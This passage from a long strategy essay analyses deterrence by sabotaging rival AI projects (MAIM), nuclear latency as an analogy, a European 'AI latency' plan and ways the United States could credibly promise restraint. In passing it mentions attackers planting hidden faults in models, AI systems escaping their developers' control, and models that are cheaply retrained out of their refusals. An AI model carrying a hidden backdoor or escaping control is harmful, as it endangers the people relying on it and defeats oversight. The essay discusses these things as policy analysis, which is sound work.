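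Whether to recommend MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether extra time would help researchers learn to control superintelligence, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one led by the United States. Suppose either future is worth 100, and nuclear war and loss of control are worth zero. If researchers have a 50 per cent chance of solving the control problem in a race and an 80 per cent chance with a long slowdown, racing is worth 50. MAIM is worth 72 if it carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war and otherwise brings a slowdown, but only 48 if the risk is 40 per cent. Someone who expects MAIM could therefore still want to prevent it.

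### Whether the project is visible

Rivals can see large data centres much more easily than they can see what the computers are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this could produce two opposite errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

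Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage to provide much of the missing information about rivals' progress. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and security at most AI companies is poor. But a spy who can see how close a project is to superintelligence can probably also steal the work, and Arnold points out that the victim will have trouble telling whether the spy came to monitor the project or to steal from it.

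Theft might be better for peace than sabotage. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, written from the MAIM paper's viewpoint, calls stealing a model a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft does this without destroying anything. But the leading country would probably respond by improving its security, which would also hide its progress.

For this reason, Delaney says that supporters of MAIM might advise American companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. That would be awkward for the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company left open to Chinese spies may be open to other thieves too.

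### Whether the rival knows where to stop

Hendrycks's main proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He distinguishes this from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. An intelligence recursion is a much clearer threshold than, for example, "artificial general intelligence", and it is the most likely route to a sudden lead.

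The trouble is that partly automated research can become fully automated by degrees, a process strategists call salami slicing. Suppose a company hands over another 5 per cent of its research work to AI every three months. It would go from half automated to fully automated in two and a half years, and no quarter would look very different from the one before. A rival that objected at 80 per cent would have to explain why it had accepted 75.

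MIRI adds that a threshold at full automation comes very late and leaves little room for error. An earlier threshold would be hard to define, because general improvements to AI models also make them better at AI research. A company trying to build the best programming model may improve its ability to do AI research without intending or expecting to.

Defenders of MAIM reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it were sure nobody would shoot them down.

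Vague threats can deter, as these examples show, but in both cases the target can easily stay well away from the danger. A Russian pilot can turn back, and a government can leave a power grid alone. An AI company approaches the threshold just by improving its products, and it would have to give up much of its business to stay at a safe distance. A vague MAIM threat is therefore harder to comply with, and its target is more likely to test it.

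Lonergan expects deterring the development of a future AI capability to be harder than deterring a particular use of AI. A state that cannot describe the capability it fears will struggle to say what its rival must not build. The rival must also believe that complying will keep it safe. If China would sabotage American data centres whether or not AI companies slowed down, its threat would give the companies no reason to slow down. A threat may have to influence these companies rather than the American government, and their aims may differ from the government's.

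Inspections could make a threshold clearer, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations unless it can detect them, and it needs inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by suggesting that states could begin with espionage and crude thresholds, talk to each other about what worries them, and add inspections later. That is possible, but thresholds would then be vaguest in the early years, when states would also have the worst information.

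### Whether sabotage would gain enough time

Delaney lists methods ranging from cyberattacks and hired criminals who cut fibre-optic cables to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. The milder ones are more likely but usually less effective. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and keep earlier copies of a model, so they can restore the last good copy after an attack. It also says that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies use many kinds of hardware in many places, and could protect much of it simply by switching off the power.

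MIRI describes tabletop exercises about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed progress but never stopped it. The sample is limited, as MIRI acknowledges, and the results reflect what players and organisers thought sabotage could do.

Other considerations suggest that sabotage could be more effective. Frontier AI development depends on a few very large sites, and a break in the supply of advanced chips could last for months or years. An attacker could also plant hidden faults in a model, or claim to have done so, which might stop the owner from trusting it with military work. Delaney thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set AI back by years by damaging electronics, but that would be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

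The threat of sabotage will stop a government only if it makes going ahead worth less than stopping. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the government, the project costs 10, and stopping is worth nothing. If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of ending the project, going ahead is still worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The government will stop only if sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed, or if the saboteur adds a punishment that leaves it more than 30 worse off. MIRI expects this to push states towards attacks on other targets, which are more dangerous than attacks that only block the project.

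The answer changes if the saboteur offers to stop as well. If a joint halt is worth 40 to the government because it no longer fears its rival, the 60 per cent chance is enough to make it stop. Delaney expects China to accept limits on its own AI if it is worried enough to attack. Without such limits, sabotage can reverse the race. If the United States is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back nine, China is then three months ahead, and the United States has the same reason to attack that China had.

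Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The threat of sabotage would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. If the rival protected its project, ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would know that it had hostile aims.

Protection is weak evidence of hostility, though, because a country that has heard threats against its data centres has an obvious defensive reason to protect them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict. A Chinese official who accepted the reasoning behind MAIM might read that as preparation for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack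 and other sabotage, only missile threats would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Whether a nuclear power would believe the threat

The attacker in MAIM always faces a rival whose nuclear weapons still work, because the attack is meant to happen before AI can change that. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

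Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague warnings can deter. Both pairs of writers may be right, but the example supports the critics more. If uncertainty about the American response deters China from attacking the power grid, it should also deter attacks on data centres. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising severe retaliation.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The credible threats are therefore mostly of covert or digital attacks. In an earlier critique, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia.

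Escalating cautiously would help make threats of sabotage credible. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, but the United States would find it harder to dismiss a series of increasingly damaging cyberattacks as a bluff. Delaney thinks the American public would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but he worries that politicians would see concessions as weakness.

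Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage self-defence because they think a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression. But Americans who thought they were building better software, or trying to stay ahead of China, would probably see the sabotage as the first attack.

### A breakthrough with nothing new to see

Better algorithms on existing computers are the hardest case for MAIM. Suppose American officials believe that automating AI research on a dangerous scale would take a million chips. A Chinese company has 100,000 chips, which it uses for ordinary commercial work, and its researchers then discover how to make each chip ten times as productive. The company can now cross the threshold without buying more chips, constructing a building or using more electricity.

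DeepSeek's R1, the cheap model that surprised American officials in early 2025, is a small precedent, because its developers credited their success partly to better algorithms. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold takes this as a sign that watching chips and data centres is not enough. DeepSeek made its advance public by releasing the model, but a company or government close to superintelligence would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

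Suppose the Chinese company needs 12 months to get from automated research to a decisive lead. If American spies need five months to find out, officials need two to decide, and sabotage takes two to prepare and carry out, the attack comes after nine months, while there is still time to prevent the lead. If the new algorithms also cut the 12 months to six, the attack comes three months too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time between automated research and a decisive lead at months to years. Arnold also considers Nick Bostrom's scenario of minutes, hours or days, in which sabotage would be hopeless unless it were automatic.

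The United States could prepare by hiding software in Chinese data centres years in advance. That might save two months, but if China found the software, the discovery would look like the start of an attack. Because the new method could run on any suitable computers, the United States might have to attack most of China's commercial AI industry to be sure of stopping the method's use.

A lower threshold would give more warning. MIRI suggests setting it at advanced chip production or at large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. To allow for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the limit in this example would have to fall from a million chips to 100,000, which would cover the company's existing business. Another tenfold improvement would require a limit of 10,000. MIRI accepts that its approach would prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay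 some of the benefits.

A false rumour of a breakthrough would cause almost as much trouble as a real one, because even if inspectors can count chips, a company cannot easily prove that none of its researchers has had an important idea. Arnold describes a spiral much like the one Schelling feared in nuclear crises, in which each government considers attacking because it expects to be attacked.

MAIM would deter in this case only if the people who made the discovery expected someone to leak it. People at a large company with poor security may often expect that, but a small, secret government team is much less likely to. Two things make the case less frightening. Delaney thinks such a jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been. And if the new system still had to build satellites or undersea sensors before it could threaten nuclear forces, rivals would get a second warning,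 though Mazarr and his co-authors think that by then the leader might be able to prevent an attack.

### When the threats would help

Threats of sabotage would be most likely to steady relations if frontier AI continued to need a few huge data centres, if automated research took a year or more to produce a large lead, and if cyberattacks could delay a project without killing anyone. The saboteur would also have to limit its own AI, and both governments would have to leave their projects open to inspection or attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a standoff based on sabotage may be the default and would probably be safer than an arms race, although countries could still build a system that escapes their control.

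The danger would be greatest if one country were pulling far ahead and about to finish a protected site that only missiles could reach. Its rival would have to decide whether to attack before the site was finished, based on ambiguous evidence. A war over Taiwan would increase the danger. Delaney expects strikes on American data centres to seem less outlandish once the two countries are fighting.

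Some of the conditions that help threats of sabotage work exist now. Computing power is concentrated, security is poor, and the leading countries are probably months apart. But under these conditions neither government has much reason to fear domination, and Mazarr sees little sign that either expects a sudden strategic defeat. If that fear grew, both would have more reason to disperse their computers and guard their secrets, so the threat would become less reliable as governments came to want it.

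Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that most of these dangers come from the race itself. If frightened governments are going to attack AI projects anyway, it would be better for them to have agreed warnings, mild first steps and a way to talk. This is persuasive if leaders already believe superintelligence would be decisive, but less so if they don't, because adopting MAIM as a doctrine would lead them to see a rival's data centres as a threat to their survival.

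Suppose that without MAIM there is a 20 per cent chance that leaders come to fear a rival's superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of war if they do. The total risk of war is then 4 per cent. If MAIM halves the chance that this fear leads to war but raises the chance of the fear arising to 50 per cent, the total risk rises to 5 per cent.

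## Whether unused capability can itself deter

A state that fears sabotage or attack may hope that its unfinished capability will protect it, because an attacker has to consider what the victim could build once a war started. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". At the time, Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no bomb.

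Nearly all the evidence on whether unused capability can deter comes from nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. Even that evidence is mixed, and AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that mostly weaken this kind of deterrence.

### Deterrence without weapons

In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, so aggression would still end in annihilation, but there would be no assembled weapons to launch by accident. Schell compared this to experienced chess players ending a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Some readers who had hoped to escape deterrence were disappointed. McFarlane (1984), reviewing the book, complained that Schell's plan to abolish nuclear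 weapons relied on continuing the policy behind them.

In the 1990s Michael Mazarr, who has more recently criticised MAIM, developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". He thought it could greatly reduce nuclear danger, but admitted in 1997 that the analysis was too rudimentary for a final case. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea "appallingly poor". Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, objected that it depended on leaders everywhere being wise and far-sighted.

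These writers were arguing about a disarmed world that nobody has observed. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann (2024) asks whether states without nuclear weapons have benefited from being able to build them while other states had arsenals, which history can help to answer.

### A threat to arm

The mildest nuclear threat is to build a bomb without necessarily using it. In 1961 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Such threats can work because most governments don't want a rival to acquire nuclear weapons, which would limit what they could do to that rival. These threats are also easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

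But the punishment is fairly light, and threatening it works only if the other side expects to avoid it by behaving well. A state that is plainly building a bomb anyway cannot deter others by threatening to build one. Nasser's warning did not stop Israel, which most observers think had assembled its first weapon by 1967.

### Delayed retaliation

A state can also threaten to finish a bomb during a war and use it. Even a small chance of this can deter an attacker because the punishment is so large. For example, an attacker that expects to gain 30 from the war and would lose 500 in a nuclear attack should hold back if it thinks the victim has more than a 6 per cent chance of carrying out the threat.

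An attacker that expects to win before the defender can build a weapon may reasonably give that weapon no weight. Germany and the Soviet Union took a little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939. In a talk about his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann said that the defender would probably have to be days from a bomb for latency to help against a fast invasion aimed at overthrowing its government. Many disputes are less extreme, but the defender then has less reason to use a nuclear weapon.

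Doubt about whether a state already has a weapon can make the delay seem shorter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear device by April 1991. The American general commanding the coalition against him worried that Iraq might already have one. The coalition attacked anyway and liberated Kuwait in February 1991. Fuhrmann thinks relying on such doubt is the approach most likely to provoke an attack.

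### Bargaining for concessions

Latency may be more useful for winning concessions from an ally than for deterring an enemy. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies states that offered to limit their nuclear programmes in exchange for US concessions. Italy wanted more military help through NATO. South Korea tried to acquire the means to produce plutonium in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving, and North Korea demanded energy assistance in the early 1990s. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in return for sanctions relief.

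A state that bargains this way has to convince the United States both that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will not build one if it receives concessions. Making one claim more believable tends to make the other less so, and Volpe therefore argues that there is a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Suppose, for example, that a new nuclear power would do the United States 100 units of harm. The United States should then offer concessions worth at most 100 times the amount by which they reduce the probability of a bomb.

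| Stage of the programme | Chance of a bomb if refused | Chance of a bomb if paid | Most the United States should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Able to produce bomb material | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| Nearly finished | 90% | 80% | 10 |

In Volpe's cases of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, the countries had the best bargaining position when they could enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Fuhrmann is more optimistic about states that have gone further, which he thinks can still reassure others by keeping to treaties and by not working on explosives or preparing a test site. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, reports that using latent nuclear capability as leverage failed for many of the states that tried it.

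### What the statistics show

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan (2010) warned that studies of latency often measured the wrong thing. He also criticised journalists, diplomats and scholars for misreading international inspectors' reports and exaggerating how many states could build a bomb quickly. Later researchers have mostly counted plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because producing the material is by far the hardest step. Of the 18 countries that have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded, and they took an average of 15 years to build a large plant.

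Fuhrmann and his collaborators found about 250 enrichment and plutonium plants, from laboratories to commercial factories, in 33 countries. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and cooperation, uses an earlier count of 31 countries and compares it with the 13 that have ever had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts only ten nuclear-armed countries, apparently because he leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and returned them. On either count, most countries with the hardest part of the technology never acquired nuclear weapons.

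In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark examined how having these plants related to various military and bargaining outcomes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence" and expected it to do Iran more harm than good.

Fuhrmann gets a different answer by separating states that were racing to build a bomb from those that were keeping the option open. One of his tests covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. Similarity rose by 8 to 12 per cent for at least six years after one rival acquired the technology without racing for a bomb, but fell by 10 to 32 per cent if that state was racing. He also found that states keeping the option open faced fewer international crises and were able to deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. American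 allies among them eventually received more American troops.

The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of starting a crisis in any year, and that latency cuts this to 8 per cent if the latent state is restrained but raises it to 14 per cent if it is racing. If two-thirds of latent states are restrained, the average is still 10 per cent, and a study that did not separate restrained states from racing ones would find no effect. Fuhrmann criticises earlier work on roughly these grounds. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) accept that the spread of latency could be both harmful and beneficial, and think very little is known about it.

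UN votes are only distantly related to decisions about war and peace. A rival that votes with a latent state more often may be showing respect for its nuclear potential, or relations may have improved for some other reason. Fuhrmann tries to separate these explanations by matching similar cases and comparing changes over time, but he regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies. Deterrence also depends on what rivals thought a state was doing, and his data record only its actual activities.

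Iran's former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that once Iran could make its own nuclear fuel, its neighbours would realise that attacking it would be foolhardy. His prediction failed in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran even though American intelligence did not think it was building a bomb. Fuhrmann's theory can explain the attacks if the attackers did not believe Iran would refrain from building one. But if latent deterrence depends on the attacker's beliefs, a state can have little confidence in advance that it will work.

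### Japan

Japan has taken nuclear latency about as far as a state can while still looking restrained. It can extract plutonium, but it accepts international inspections and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it to build nuclear weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude bomb within a year. Some analysts think two years is more realistic, while others think it would take less than six months.

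Strategists call it hedging when a state shortens the time it would need to build a bomb without deciding to build one. Some Japanese officials have seen their country's nuclear capacity this way. One former defence minister said it had "very great defensive deterrent functions", and another called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. An unnamed defence ministry official said he thought Japan would begin building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, even without a nuclear warhead.

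Those statements show what the officials believed, but it is much harder to tell whether Japan's latent capacity has deterred anyone. Japan has also had American protection and troops throughout the period, and either could explain why no country has attacked it. Its latent capacity did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, probably because North Korea was more worried about the United States. Nor would it deter minor provocations, such as the brief entry of Russian military aircraft into Japanese airspace in January 2006, because nobody would expect Japan to build a bomb in response.

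The best evidence that Japan has gained from its latency comes from its relations with its ally, the United States. During the Cold War, Japanese officials pressed the United States to return Okinawa, which it had occupied since 1945, by threatening to keep Japan's civilian nuclear programme free of restrictions. The United States returned the islands in 1972. Volpe treats this as a case of successful bargaining, although the United States had other reasons to satisfy an important ally.

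### A European version for AI

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) use Japan as their model for what they call "AI latency". They think Europe cannot afford to compete with the leading American and Chinese developers, and they cite an estimate that an independent European digital industry would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But Europe would have nothing to fall back on if it relied only on foreign models and lost access to them. They want Europe to use the best models available while keeping the ability to build a "good enough" replacement quickly in a crisis.

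They propose a coalition of willing countries, each with its own centre of expertise. France might use the AI company Mistral, and Britain its AI Security Institute. The coalition would need five things:

- a permanent programme for adapting open-weight models, and for distilling them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one
- shared computers and datasets on its own territory
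- people who understand every stage of building a model
- governments that routinely practise switching from one supplier's model to another's
- an agreed trigger for building a full replacement, similar to the clause in the NATO treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Singapore already does something like the first of these. Its SEA-LION programme adapts American and Chinese open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, without trying to match the companies that made them.

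The proposal makes sense as a form of resilience. Suppose that losing foreign models would cost Europe 10 a month, and that a European replacement would cut that to 2. If Europe had prepared and could build the replacement in three months, it would lose 72 over two years (3 × 10 + 21 × 2). If it had not prepared and took 18 months, it would lose 192. Preparation would also deter coercion in a limited sense by making it less rewarding, since a foreign government that threatened to cut Europe off could no longer demand concessions worth 192.

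Ward-Jackson and McBride say in one sentence that AI latency would deliver deterrence, but do not explain what it would deter or how. Rivals worry about Japan's plutonium because even a crude bomb could destroy a city. A replacement AI model that kept tax offices and hospitals running would not harm an invader. To deter a military attack, Europe would also have to field a military version and convince the attacker that it would harm its forces. Britain and France already have nuclear weapons, so it is unclear what a promise to build a second-best AI model would add.

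Bargaining looks more promising. A European government that could switch to its own model, or to one adapted from a Chinese model, might persuade the United States to guarantee it access to American models. This would be more like Japan's use of its nuclear programme in bargaining over Okinawa than like any Japanese threat to North Korea.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

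**There is no clear line between armed and unarmed.** A threat to arm requires a visible difference between the two. Schelling suggested in the 1970s that this difference was already blurred for nuclear weapons. He said that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) proposes describing a state's nuclear potential as a schedule of how many weapons of what size it could produce by what date.

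A similar schedule for AI could show how capable a model a country could build, how many copies it could run, and how soon. But a nuclear state still has to take a conspicuous step, such as testing a bomb or expelling inspectors. A country that adapts AI models every week for its hospitals and armed forces has no equivalent step to hold back, so it cannot easily promise restraint in return for good behaviour. Europe would even have trouble deciding when to activate its own plan. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest export restrictions or disrupted access to models as possible triggers, but warn that disagreement over the threshold could cause paralysis.

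AI models lose their relative value much faster than nuclear weapons do. A bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would still kill an estimated 84,000 people if it exploded over Houston today, no matter how much better other countries' bombs had become. But if Europe took a year to build a model as good as the world's best had been when it started, the leading models could by then complete cyber tasks almost six times as long as Europe's could, at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

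Having a weaker model than the enemy matters little for resilience, because a model that could sort documents last year can still sort them. It matters more for retaliation, because the enemy can use its better model to find and repair the flaws that the weaker one would attack. An inferior nuclear weapon can still be used to retaliate unless the enemy has a nearly perfect missile defence.

**Suppliers can withhold chips.** Japan's plutonium is already in Japan, but most countries import advanced AI chips. A government prepared to cut off Europe's access to AI models might well stop selling it chips too. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss this danger. Computers on European soil would help if Europe bought them before the crisis. Davis similarly argues that once a country has a technology, export controls in general work only as far as that country's intentions allow.

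The size of the chip stockpile would then determine how long a replacement model would take. If the model required 100,000 chips for three months, a coalition with 25,000 would need a year. Europe also has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But using that leverage would take years to hurt anyone, since existing factories could keep running for some time.

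Nuclear suppliers have tried similar pressure. When South Korea wanted to buy a plutonium plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador urged his government to make clear that the whole security relationship was at stake. A latent state is therefore most exposed to such pressure while it is acquiring its capacity, and for AI that period never quite ends, because outdated chips must be replaced.

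**People can copy or steal models.** This is the one difference that clearly helps a latent state, because the state can start from a published open-weight model. But rivals can download the same model. If Europe improved it in secret, a rival could steal the improved version and prepare defences before a war began. A rival that stole one bomb's worth of plutonium would gain far less, and inspectors would probably notice the loss.

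Because AI models are easy to copy, having one is also a weaker sign that a state is serious. Extracting plutonium takes years of expensive work, so rivals take notice when a state does it. According to Fuhrmann, Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb about equally fast in the early 1980s, but only Argentina was then producing the material, and only Argentina worried other governments. A government that downloaded a model would probably attract as little attention as Belgium did.

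### The race to rearm

Schelling objected mainly that a world of latent nuclear powers would be dangerous in a crisis. If a major war looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding their weapons, and would hurry to rebuild its own. Whoever finished first could bomb the others' laboratories, or threaten to attack unless inspectors were allowed in to dismantle them. Each government would consider this self-defence. Schelling expected that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because a dozen or so countries would keep hair-trigger mobilisation plans with targets already chosen.

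History gives Schelling some support. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but within six years the United States had invented, built and used them. Bollfrass (2009) replies in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling's argument assumes the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons makes them irresistible in a major crisis. If they are less useful than he assumes, governments have less reason to race for them.

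A more practical reply is to make winning the race less valuable by dispersing nuclear facilities. A country with its first two or three bombs cannot destroy twenty well-separated sites. Brazil, for example, has nine sensitive nuclear fuel plants and six reactors spread across four states. Schelling himself thought dispersal had done much to protect American nuclear missiles, since no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one Minuteman. Some equipment is also easy to hide. Before the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden.

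Suppose a government would lose 100 if a rival rearmed first and destroyed its capacity, and would lose 10 in sanctions and public alarm by starting to rearm itself. It has three sites, and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, so the chance of losing all three is about 73 per cent. The government should start rearming if it thinks there is more than a 14 per cent chance that its rival has started. With twenty sites, the chance of losing them all falls to 12 per cent, and the government can wait until it is 82 per cent sure. Protecting capacity in this way gives a state much less reason to rearm out of fear, though it does not stop a state that is determined to race.

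The reply works only if the sites can replace one another. Schelling warned of a "perverse" kind of dispersal, in which a weapon has several essential parts in different places and an enemy can disable it by destroying any one of them. Storing warheads far from their missiles could have this effect.

A government can keep copies of a finished AI model in a hundred places, and it would still have the model if 99 of them were destroyed. But running the model at scale also requires chips, electricity and skilled people. A European coalition that kept its researchers in France, its computers in Germany and its data in Britain could lose the whole capability through an attack on any one of those countries. If failures were independent and each of four essential parts had a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the whole system would have only a 66 per cent chance. Four countries that each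 had such a system would have about a 99 per cent chance of keeping at least one, although they would have to pay for everything four times.

The United States and China are already developing AI as fast as they can, so neither could threaten to start. In a crisis, they might race to move chips from commercial to military work. Speed would matter most in cyber operations, where the side that mobilised first might disrupt the other's data centres before they had switched. Schelling wrote that preparations in a crisis should either be invisible, so that they alarm nobody, or so visible that the enemy can tell when they are not happening. Switching a data centre to military work would be hard to see, so it would alarm nobody at first, but neither side could reassure the other by holding back.

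## How states could reassure one another

A leading state would have less reason to fear sabotage or attack if its rivals believed that it would never use AI to conquer or subjugate them. The commitment problem makes this hard to achieve, because the state would have to keep its promise even after AI had made it safe to break. Patell and Guest examine how the United States, the country they think most likely to get far ahead, could make such a promise believable. They call this strategy "restraint" and argue that it is in the country's own interest, since a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even for the winner.

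### Promises backed by costs

A promise is more believable if the state making it has something to lose. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost. One way to compare them is to consider an aggressive government that would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and attaches a cost of 120 to its promise.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Result if it dominates its rivals | Result if it holds back |
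|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 100 | 0 |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | −20 | 0 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | −20 | −120 |
| Instalment | Over the following years, whatever it does | −20 | −120 |
| Reducible | Now, but it gets the payment back if it keeps its promise | −20 | 0 |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive government is still 100 better off if it goes on to dominate than if it doesn't. Such a government can even be more willing to incur them, because it ends up at −20, while one with no wish to dominate ends up at −120.

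The other two costs work in this example because the cost of breaking the promise, 120, is more than the gain, 100. If the cost were 80, the government would break its promise and come out 20 ahead. When the cost is large enough, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the rival is safe without learning which kind it faced. An aggressive government would refuse to make the promise only if it preferred an immediate war to holding an advantage it could never use.

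A penalty that large is hard to find. A state usually commits itself by making a public promise and risking its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings.

Congress could further discourage the president from using force by requiring consultation first, but the wording would determine which attacks the requirement covered. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A fast attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

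A reducible cost would work like a deposit. The United States could place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack, so Patell and Guest suggest depositing something it can use in the meantime. For example, American companies could keep AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

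American policy is moving the other way. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Future power and future leaders

The cost also has to be large enough to matter to a state that AI has made much more powerful. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. If AI made that economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be only about 0.3 per cent, and dominating the world might be worth more. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

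A rival must also allow for the type-shift problem, the chance that a restrained state will later turn aggressive. In an earlier example, the rival attacked if it put that chance above 10 per cent. If each new American president has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to dominate, the chance that at least one is willing is just under 10 per cent over two presidencies and 14 per cent over three. A rival might therefore trust each president individually but still attack because it expects the American advantage to last beyond two presidencies.

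Regular diplomacy helps a little by giving rivals fresh evidence about the people in power. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or trying to change its regime (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. An aggressive government could easily make such statements too. They would be more credible if officials repeated them for years and acted accordingly.

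### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee would make domination difficult or impossible, whoever was president. One version would limit AI models. A developer could remove the abilities most useful for attacking other countries, or train its models to refuse such work. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model's specification, the document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave.

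Training AI models to refuse to design weapons would be a modest signal but a poor guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to comply. A model that refused to design weapons might still discover a material that people then used in them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Training each model to refuse to help build such a successor would make AI systems' goals hard to change, which would be dangerous if those goals turned out to be wrong.

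A rival would have to confirm that every known American model had the restriction and that no secret model lacked it. The second task is much harder because the rival would have to check the whole country for data centres that could train a secret model.

The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. In 1987, Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. That rule is fairly simple, because the missile only has to detect its own location. A rule against striking first would require the missile to determine who started the war, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information. But the airspace rule would also prevent nuclear retaliation, so no nuclear power could accept it for its whole arsenal, and a rival would still fear the unrestricted weapons.

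A third version would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, which would restore UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But there, powerful states were punishing a weaker one, whereas a dominant United States might be able to disable the mechanism. Its enemies would also have good reason to trigger the mechanism with a false alarm. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

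### Why a rival's doubts help

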